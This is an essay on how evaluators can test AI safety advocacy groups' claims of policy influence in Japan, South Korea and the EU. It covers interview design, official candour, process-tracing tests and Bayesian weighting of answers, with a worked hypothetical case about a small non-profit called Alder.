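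Officials in Tokyo also have legal and career reasons to be careful. Japan's National Public Service Act forbids them to reveal secrets they learned at work, even after they leave, much as the rules in Brussels do. *The turf wars between politicians and bureaucrats in Tokyo* (The Japan Times, August 2026) described the unusual transfer of Jun Hitotsumatsu, a senior Finance Ministry official who had seemed a candidate for the ministry's top civil service post. A senior official in the prime minister's office had reportedly explained the move by saying, "He was uncooperative." Officials who read that story could see a risk in telling a researcher that a minister's favourite policy came from a lobby group.

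Werner (2004) published long interviews with Masayuki Ishii, a former Bank of Japan official. Werner found that few people with experience of central bank operations would talk candidly on the record, but he was describing central bankers in general. If people in the same job are equally guarded in other countries, the job could explain a Japanese official's silence without anything specific to Japan.

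### How an outside idea becomes the ministry's own

*Nemawashi* originally meant digging around a tree's roots before moving it. In an office, it means talking to everyone affected by a proposal before the formal meeting, so that objections come up early and the meeting can be short. Suppose an AI safety group suggests a paragraph on testing to one official. That official mentions it to a colleague, who adjusts it to suit another ministry, whose staff then ask for an exception. By the time of the meeting, several people have changed the paragraph and each may think of it as partly theirs, but the minutes record only that everyone agreed.

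An American who worked in the same country as some of Hartley's Japanese interviewees complained of a similar problem, saying "we know what goes in and we know what comes out". To learn what happens in between, an evaluator could ask who received the paragraph first and what each person changed. Asking what was said at the meeting would miss most of this.

*Nemawashi* has parallels in Europe. Negotiators in Brussels also settle a great deal before formal sessions, and the source of a Dutch proposal can likewise be lost by the time it reaches a compromise text. The English-language literature on Japanese decision-making is fairly old. Vogel (1985), for example, contains papers from a January 1973 conference, held long before the electoral and administrative reforms of the 1990s. An evaluator should check how a particular ministry works now before assuming it follows the textbook procedure.

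Advisory councils, or *shingikai*, can also hide where an idea came from. A ministry typically chooses the members, who may be professors, business leaders, union representatives or journalists. Its officials act as the secretariat, so they set the agenda, invite speakers and draft the report that the members discuss. The ministry can then present a bill as the result of independent advice.

This arrangement can mislead an evaluator in two ways. If a council member repeats a group's proposal and the secretariat writes it into the report, officials may remember it as the council's idea or their own. Critics have also long suspected that ministries use these councils to give outside approval to decisions they have already made. If so, a proposal that seems to come from an outside speaker may have started with the official who invited them.

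Japan developed its AI policy through advisory bodies. The government set up an AI Strategy Council in 2023 under Yutaka Matsuo, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo. A study group under the council published an interim report in February 2025, a few months before the AI Promotion Act passed. An evaluator could ask the secretariat who suggested each speaker and what the report's first draft contained. Since 2017, ministries have also had to keep records of meetings with outsiders that affect policy, under government guidelines. These records might help confirm the order of events.

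The drafting procedure can explain why outside groups lose credit, without assuming that Japanese officials dislike standing out. Officials treat the text as their own because they draft it, as they do in the European Commission. Culture might still affect how readily an official corrects the record, but to show this, the evaluator would need to find an official who clearly remembered the outside source and chose not to mention it.

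#### What surveys of Japanese officials found

For decades, Japanese officials have been willing to answer questions about influence. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians in Policymaking*, Muramatsu and Krauss (1984) used a systematic survey of 251 higher civil servants and 101 legislators to test the popular view that bureaucrats ran Japan, either alone or with big business and the governing Liberal Democratic Party.

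In *Japanese politics after the end of economic miracle*, Muramatsu, Nonaka and colleagues compared surveys of officials, legislators and interest group leaders from 2001 to 2004 with two earlier rounds. Officials rated their own influence lower than in the earlier rounds. Politicians depended less on them for information, and the channels between interest groups and government had narrowed since the party realignment of 1993.

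The decline in Japanese officials' self-rated influence makes more sense as a response to political change than as a culturally approved answer, which should not have changed much within a generation. Officials may also have found it less acceptable to boast once politicians and newspapers began to attack the bureaucracy. The surveys covered influence in general, so they do not show whether officials would credit a particular group with a specific clause.

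*Interest Group Politics and Its Transformation in Japan* used four rounds of surveys between 1997 and 2017 and found that interest groups still gained influence through contact with the Liberal Democratic Party and the bureaucracy, though this pattern was weakening. An AI safety group without such contacts may need a professor or a member of parliament to take its idea to a ministry. An evaluator should interview that person too, because the official who received the idea may never have heard of the group.

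### Who remembers and who may speak in Seoul

South Korean officials commonly change posts every year or two. Legislators had been submitting AI bills since 2020, and the AI Basic Act passed in December 2024. If each official stayed 18 months, about three people would have held the same post during those four and a half years. The first might remember a group's original memo, the second might have rewritten the relevant clause, and the third might have handled the final vote. An evaluator who interviews only the current official could be talking to a fourth person, who knows about these events only from a file.

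Staff rotation can lead officials to give outside groups too much or too little credit. A new official might rely on a group that has followed the bill from the start and accept its account of events as the ministry's own. Or the official might find the clause already in the draft and assume that a predecessor thought of it. Both mistakes can happen without anyone being polite or secretive. Japanese institutions also move their staff often, and Hartley advises interviewers to find out quickly how long someone has been in the post.

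Researchers at state-funded institutes and staff of parliamentary committees may remember further back than ministry officials, because they often follow a subject while several officials come and go. South Korea's National Assembly publishes committee minutes and staff reviews of bills, which an evaluator can use to work out who held which post when a clause changed.

Because of ministry hierarchy, the officials who know whether a group's paper influenced a policy may not be the ones allowed to speak about it. A deputy director might read the paper and draft a clause, which then goes up to a director and a director-general. The director-general can speak for the ministry but may never have seen the paper. If the evaluator interviews both together, the deputy director will probably let the director-general answer.

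The deputy director may be staying silent to protect their career, since the director-general may influence their appraisal and next posting. A junior official in Paris would have similar reasons to stay quiet. Many people would instead attribute the silence to Confucian respect for seniority. Interviewing the deputy director alone after they transfer to another ministry could help separate the two explanations. If they then speak freely about their old boss, fear for their career was probably more important than respect for rank.

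A change of government can affect officials' answers even when they keep the same jobs. The National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol on 14 December 2024 and passed the AI Basic Act 12 days later. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, won the presidential election in June 2025. Officials who had worked on the law under Yoon then answered to Lee. Some may prefer not to credit a group that was close to the previous administration, and others may exaggerate the role of outsiders to make the law seem less like Yoon's. These incentives will change again with the next government, so an evaluator should record the date of each interview.

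South Korea's Improper Solicitation and Graft Act, in force since September 2016, forbids officials to accept more than 1 million won at once from the same person, whether or not the money relates to their work. Smaller gifts from people with an interest in an official's decisions are generally illegal too, with limited exceptions such as meals of up to 50,000 won. An official may therefore be nervous about describing a dinner or a paid speech at a group's conference, even if it broke no rule.

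The same law makes an exception for civic groups that propose changes to laws or policies in the public interest. An official who says "we used their proposal" is therefore not admitting to an improper favour. An evaluator could mention this exception if the official seems worried. Meeting in the official's office and paying no fee would also be wise, so that the interview itself doesn't raise questions about a gift. No study appears to have examined whether the law has changed what officials tell researchers, so its effect on candour is a guess.

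### Introductions, interpreters and foreign interviewers

Hartley obtained interviews by posting formal letters to people he had never met. His experience suggests that an introduction from someone the official trusts isn't always necessary, although advice on research in East Asia often stresses it. He wrote in English, Japanese and the language of the host country, enclosed a business card and had a native speaker check the polite forms in the Japanese version. He says his success rate was much higher than that of colleagues who sent emails, but he gives no figures. The letters may also have worked because he was a university researcher asking about the interviewees' own work, which most people like to discuss.

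If an AI safety group introduces the evaluator, the official may see the interview as a favour to the group and speak too generously about its influence. An introduction from a university or a former official with no connection to the group would be safer.

An official who agrees to an interview may ask for the questions in advance and bring a colleague. Hartley usually refused to send questions because he feared prepared answers. An evaluator of AI policy might do better to send a list of dates and public drafts, which could prompt officials to check their files, and save questions about who deserves credit until the meeting. Hartley found that the second person usually came to cover another area of work, and only occasionally to control the message. Two officials can correct each other's dates, but neither is likely to say in front of the other that an outsider wrote their paragraph.

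Hartley also advises against asking Japanese elites to sign a consent form at the start, because the form spoils rapport. An evaluator still has to say who is paying for the study and why, but could do so in the letter and let the official consent aloud at the meeting.

Counterfactual questions are especially easy to misunderstand in a second or third language. Hartley avoids words such as "would", "could" and "might" when writing to people in that position, because learners find them difficult. But a question like "Would the duty have been in the draft if you hadn't read the paper?" depends on those words, and an official who misses the "if" may answer that the duty was in the draft. It is safer to ask short factual questions, such as "The March draft had no testing duty. The May draft had one. What happened in April?"

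Interviewing in Japanese or Korean avoids that difficulty but creates another, because speakers of both languages often leave out the subject of a sentence. An official might say "read the paper and changed the draft". An interpreter translating this into English has to choose between "I", "we" and "the minister", and the choice changes who appears to have been influenced. The evaluator should keep the original words where the official allows a recording, and ask a second translator to check the sentences that assign credit. The interpreter should also have no connection to the group or the ministry.

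It is not known whether officials in Tokyo and Seoul are franker with foreign or local interviewers, and nobody appears to have tested this by random assignment. A foreigner is outside the official's career network and can ask naive questions about how a ministry works, but the official may feel a duty to present the country well. A Korean interviewer in Seoul would understand what a vague phrase conceals, but might have attended the same university as the official's boss, which could make the official more guarded.

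The interviewer's nationality may matter less than who employs them and how much they know. A Japanese consultant whose client funds the group being evaluated has a conflict of interest that a foreign academic with no stake in the result does not. If an evaluation has the budget for two interviewers, each could interview half of the officials in comparable posts. With only ten officials the comparison would be very rough, but a large difference between the two halves in how often officials credited outsiders would be a reason not to combine their answers.

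## Designing the interviews and weighing the answers

Suppose a non-profit called Alder, which has four staff, says in its annual report that it "secured" a requirement in an EU rule that AI companies let outside testers examine their most powerful models. The Dutch government had asked for this requirement in January, but the Commission unit drafting the rule refused. The unit's February draft let companies test their own models. On 3 March, Alder sent the unit a six-page memo in favour of outside testing. The requirement appeared in the May draft and stayed in the final rule in October. A foundation that funds Alder now wants to know whether Alder's claim is true.

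### Pinning down the claim

The word "secured" in Alder's claim is too vague to test. In *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, Befani (2020) advises evaluators to name the document, who used it and which passage it affected. Alder's claim then has two parts: the unit used the memo to write the duty, and without the memo the final rule would have let companies test their own models. The evaluator should get Alder to agree to this wording before the first interview, so that nobody can weaken the claim later to fit the answers.

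Some evaluators would stop at the first part. IIED's *Clearing the fog* (2020), which draws on research in Uganda, suggests giving up on net effects and establishing whether a clearly defined process of change took place. That is easier to prove, but it doesn't show that a group made a difference, which is what the foundation is paying for. A drafter can use a group's memo even if the same advice would have reached her anyway.

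Befani also recommends testing at least a handful of competing explanations. In this case, the Dutch might have kept pressing until the unit gave in, the unit might have changed its mind on its own, or a company that sells testing services might have lobbied for the duty. Each of these deserves as much effort as the explanation that credits Alder, because an evaluator who traces every contact between Alder and the unit, but none between the unit and the testing company, will find only what Alder did.

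The World Bank advises evaluators to work out in advance what traces each step would have left. If the memo changed the draft, there should be an email forwarding it, a version of the text from March and perhaps a note to the head of unit. Writing this list before the interviews makes it harder to treat whatever turns up as confirmation.

### The questions, in order

The interviewer starts with the provision and doesn't mention Alder until the sixth question:

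1. "When did you work on this rule, and which drafts did you see?"
2. "The February draft let companies test their own models. The May draft required outside testers. What happened in between?"
3. "What other versions were people considering in March? Which did you expect to win?"
4. "Who asked for outside testing? When did you first hear it from each of them?"
5. "Who was against it, and what did they want instead?"
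6. "Alder sent your unit a paper on 3 March. Did you read it? What did you do next?"
7. "Imagine that the paper never arrived. What does your May draft say about testing?"
8. "Who else was likely to make the same point, and by when?"
9. "Without the paper, what are the chances out of 100 that the final rule still requires outside testing?"
10. "Who would disagree with you? Is there an email or a draft that would settle it?"

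The first five questions should take at least half of the hour. The answers give the evaluator dates and names to check, and they show whether the official thinks of Alder unprompted and how the official talks about outsiders. An official who has just credited the Dutch, a testing company and a professor is probably not in the habit of denying outside influence, so if that official then says Alder made no difference, the denial deserves more weight.

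Once the interviewer has named Alder, the official can guess what the study is about. The interviewer can make guessing harder by asking question 6 about two or three groups, including one that played no part, as in the placebo surveys. Question 7 is only about the official's own draft, so a negotiator who never saw the memo needs a different version: "If the May draft had left testing to the companies, what would your government have done?"

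### Whom to ask, and on what terms

About ten interviews would cover the case. The drafter and her head of unit know what happened between February and May. An official from another Commission department commented on the text, and someone else prepared the October version. The Dutch negotiator can say how hard her government was still pushing in spring. Rietig (2011) chose interviewees in a similar way for *Public pressure versus lobbying*, a study of climate talks. They included 28 government delegates, with at least two from each negotiating bloc, and 11 people from environmental groups.

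The evaluator should also interview people who opposed the duty, such as a negotiator from a government that voted against it and a lobbyist for an AI company. They don't want to flatter Alder, and they may remember when they realised they were losing. Resentment can distort their answers too, so they need the same follow-up questions as everyone else. An official who left the unit in April may be the only person who both saw the memo arrive and no longer has to protect the unit's reputation. The evaluator should interview Alder's staff first, because they can supply dates and contacts. Staff at another AI safety group can say whether they were about to send a similar memo.

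The foundation will probably have to pay, since nobody else has much reason to. It should hire an evaluator who knows the rule well and has never worked for Alder, agree a fixed fee, and promise in the contract that the evaluator may publish the findings whatever they are. It should not let Alder choose which claim to test, because a foundation that tested only the successes its grantees put forward would learn little about the rest of its grants. According to Coffman in *Week 9*, Oxfam's British branch avoids this problem by picking about eight campaigns at random each year. An outside evaluator then follows a set protocol, which includes checking other explanations for the outcome.

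*Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) lists timing among the field's unsolved problems. In June, officials' memories would be fresh and nobody would know yet whether the duty would survive, but asking about Alder during the negotiation could affect it. Two rounds of interviews would help. In June the interviewer would ask only the first five questions, which don't mention Alder, and would ask the rest after the rule passes in October. If the foundation decides on the evaluation only after the rule passes, the best it can do is a single round within a few months.

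Besides telling officials who is paying, the evaluator can offer to withhold transcripts from both Alder and the foundation, and to agree with each official on a description such as "a person who saw the drafts between February and May". Readers can then judge what the official could have known without learning their job title. They could still guess who the drafter is, so the evaluator should warn her and let her decide which details to leave out.

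### Testing the story against the evidence

Process tracing offers a way to sort what the interviews produce. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out four tests, which differ in how much a claim gains by passing and loses by failing. Three of them fit Alder's case easily:

| Test | Evidence in Alder's case | If the evaluator finds it | If it turns out not to be so |
|---|---|---|---|
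| Straw in the wind | The drafter met Alder's director in March | The claim becomes slightly more plausible | The claim becomes slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | The memo arrived before the unit wrote the duty | The claim survives, but so do its rivals | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | The May draft repeats an unusual definition from the memo | The claim gains strong support | The claim survives |

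The hoop test should come first because it takes little work and can end the inquiry. If an internal draft from 20 February already required outside testers, Alder's claim is false, even if officials praise the memo. The evaluator can check the date against meeting logs, drafts and consultation submissions.

The fourth test is doubly decisive: it confirms one explanation and eliminates all others. Collier notes that single tests of this strength are rare in social science, though several tests may have the same effect when combined. A note in which the head of unit wrote "we are switching to outside testing because of Alder's memo, and for no other reason" would come close. But officials seldom write such notes, so the absence of one would prove very little.

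Which test a piece of evidence belongs to depends on what else the evaluator knows. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a knife found on a dead man is either a smoking gun or a straw in the wind, depending on how odd it was for him to carry it. Similarly, if Alder invented the matching definition in its memo, the match is a smoking gun, at least for the claim that the unit used the memo, but it is only a straw in the wind if Alder copied the definition from an international standard that the unit also had.

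### Three accounts of one clause

Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren's EAR instrument, published in 1999, sorts evidence by who provides it. According to Dür, E stands for "ego-perception", the group's view of its own influence; A for "alter-perception", the views of other key players; and R for the researcher's own analysis.

Alder's director says the memo persuaded the unit. The drafter agrees, and says the unit refused the Dutch request in January because it believed Europe had too few qualified testers. Alder's memo listed 14 with room for new clients. The Dutch negotiator says her government got the duty included and that she has never heard of Alder. The company lobbyist thinks the unit always wanted outside testing and was waiting for an excuse.

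These answers are evenly split, and the researcher has to find out which of them the evidence supports. An email shows that the drafter telephoned five of the 14 testers on 6 March and sent her head of unit a new clause the next day. That supports her account and counts against the lobbyist's, because if the unit had only been looking for an excuse, it could have used the one it turned down in January. The email doesn't contradict the Dutch negotiator, who could not have seen what happened inside the unit. The Dutch may have made the unit want a solution, and Alder may have supplied it.

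Both could then be right that the duty would not exist without them. Counterfactual impact does not have to add up to 100%, so a foundation that funded Alder and another that funded research for the Dutch ministry could each truthfully claim full credit for the duty. Adding their claims together would count the same duty twice.

Alder's account is the weakest evidence of the three, because a group that needs successes for its annual report would probably claim one either way. The account becomes much more informative if Alder volunteers something that hurts its case, such as having taken the list of testers from a Dutch government website.

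### How far an answer should move the evaluator

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an evaluator's confidence in a claim. The evaluator needs three numbers: the chance that the claim is true, as judged before hearing the evidence (the prior), the chance of hearing that evidence if the claim is true, and the chance of hearing it if the claim is false.

chance the claim is true = (prior × chance if true) ÷ (prior × chance if true + (1 − prior) × chance if false)

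The percentages in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for officials. The claim is that without Alder's memo, the final rule would not require outside testing. We set the prior probability of this claim at 20%. A low prior is reasonable because Alder is a small group on a crowded issue, and Rietig found that lobbyists outside government delegations usually have little influence.

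Imagine 100 such claims, of which 20 are true. An official says, "Yes, they were very helpful, I doubt we'd have done it without them", and offers no details. If officials give this polite "yes" for 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones, the evaluator will hear it about 16 true claims and 40 false ones. The chance that Alder's claim is true is then 16 in 56, or about 29%. The same arithmetic gives very different results for other answers:

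| Answer (illustrative figures) | Chance of hearing it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Confidence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite "yes" without details | 80% | 50% | 29% |
| A specific, documented account | 40% | 5% | 67% |
| A denial from an official who usually denies influence | 70% | 90% | 16% |
| A denial from an official who readily credits outsiders | 20% | 80% | 6% |

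The polite "yes" raises the evaluator's estimate by only nine points because officials would often say yes even if the claim were false. A documented account like the drafter's is less common even when a claim is true, since most officials have forgotten the details or can't share them. But it is much stronger evidence because it is hard to produce when the claim is false. A habitual denier's denial of Alder's influence is almost no evidence, since that official would probably deny it either way.

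The evaluator's confidence reaches 67% because the drafter explained both how the memo changed her draft and why the Dutch request had not been enough. If she had said only that she used the memo, her account would also fit many cases in which someone else was about to supply the same list. It might then be 20% likely if the claim were false, and the evaluator's confidence would rise only to 33%.

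Documents need the same care. Befani works through a similar example, in which an organisation's strategy contains large amounts of text from another's report. She puts the chance of such a match at 50% if the organisation used the report and 5% if it didn't. Starting from even odds, the match makes it 91% likely that it used the report. Suppose the evaluator reaches 91% for Alder's memo, but thinks there is only a 30% chance that nobody else would have got the duty in:

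chance that the duty needed the memo = 0.91 × 0.30 ≈ 27%

Near-certainty that officials used a memo can therefore leave the foundation's question mostly unanswered.

### When several witnesses count as one

If three officials in the drafting unit each give the evaluator a polite "yes", treating their answers as separate evidence raises the estimated chance that Alder changed the policy from 20% to 51%. But if the head of unit had already told the other two that Alder was crucial, the three answers reflect one opinion, and the estimate should rise only to 29%, as it would after a single "yes".

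Counting a colleague's repetition of an account as independent evidence is a more serious mistake when the evidence is stronger. Two independent documented accounts would raise the chance to 94%, but one documented account and a colleague's repetition of it would leave it at 67%.

Two answers count as independent if an evaluator who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing about one from hearing the other. Colleagues who share an office rarely give independent answers, because they tend to settle on one story about how their law came about. If an official rereads an email just before the interview, the official's answers are not independent of the email, so the evaluator should treat the two as a single package of evidence. Befani describes such packages as one of the most difficult practical problems in this kind of evaluation.

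The simplest check is to ask "How do you know?" after every answer that gives someone credit. "I opened the attachment" is a firsthand account, while "everyone in the unit knew" may be hearsay. The interviewer can also ask when the official first heard that the duty came from Alder. If two people make the same mistake, such as dating the memo to April, they probably share a source.

Witnesses are more useful if they learned what they know in different ways. The drafter saw the memo change her text. One of the testers on Alder's list may remember a surprising call from the Commission on 6 March. The company lobbyist may remember a meeting on 10 March at which the unit suddenly stopped complaining about a shortage of testers. They need not have spoken to one another, and the tester and the lobbyist may never have heard of Alder, in which case they have no reason to be kind to it.

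### Are the numbers just invented precision?

This arithmetic may make guesses look like measurements. Nobody has counted how often officials politely credit a group that made no difference, the way doctors can count a medical test's false positives. There are few past evaluations to learn from. Naeve and colleagues analysed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy and found no theory-based impact evaluation of policy advocacy. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, applied the method to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana, but one case isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate.

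The numbers are also easy to skew. Doubling the drafter's 5% to 10% lowers the result from 67% to 50%, and an evaluator who likes Alder will find reasons to prefer 5%. Befani warns that when whoever commissioned the evaluation has a stake in confirming a claim, low estimates of how often the evidence would appear if the claim were false should raise suspicion.

Using ranges instead of single numbers shows how uncertain the result is. Suppose the prior is between 10% and 30%, and a polite "yes" is 70% to 90% likely if the claim is true and 40% to 70% likely if it is false. After a polite "yes", the claim is between 10% and 49% likely. If the documented account is 30% to 50% likely when the claim is true and 3% to 10% likely when it is false, the claim is between 25% and 88% likely after that account. That range is too wide to support a statement like "Alder's claim is 67% likely to be true".

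The comparison between the two answers is more reliable. Across the full range of figures, the documented account is at least three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, while the polite "yes" is at most 2.25 times as likely. An evaluator who accepts these ranges should therefore give the documented account more weight, whatever their prior.

An evaluator who leaves out the numbers is still guessing. Writing "a senior official confirmed Alder's role" as evidence assumes that officials seldom say such things about groups that made no difference, but nobody can dispute the assumption because it is unstated. If the report puts the chance of a polite "yes" about such a group at 50%, someone who has worked in the Commission can reply that it should be 80%, and everyone can see that the "yes" would then not be evidence of influence. The evaluator could base the figure,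 at least roughly, on officials' answers about groups that played no part.

Two people should separately write down their estimates before reading the transcripts. The published report should include both sets of estimates and state the conclusion in words, such as "more likely than not", with the range beside it. The foundation should not use the results to rank Alder at 29% above another group at 25%, because the method can't detect a difference that small.
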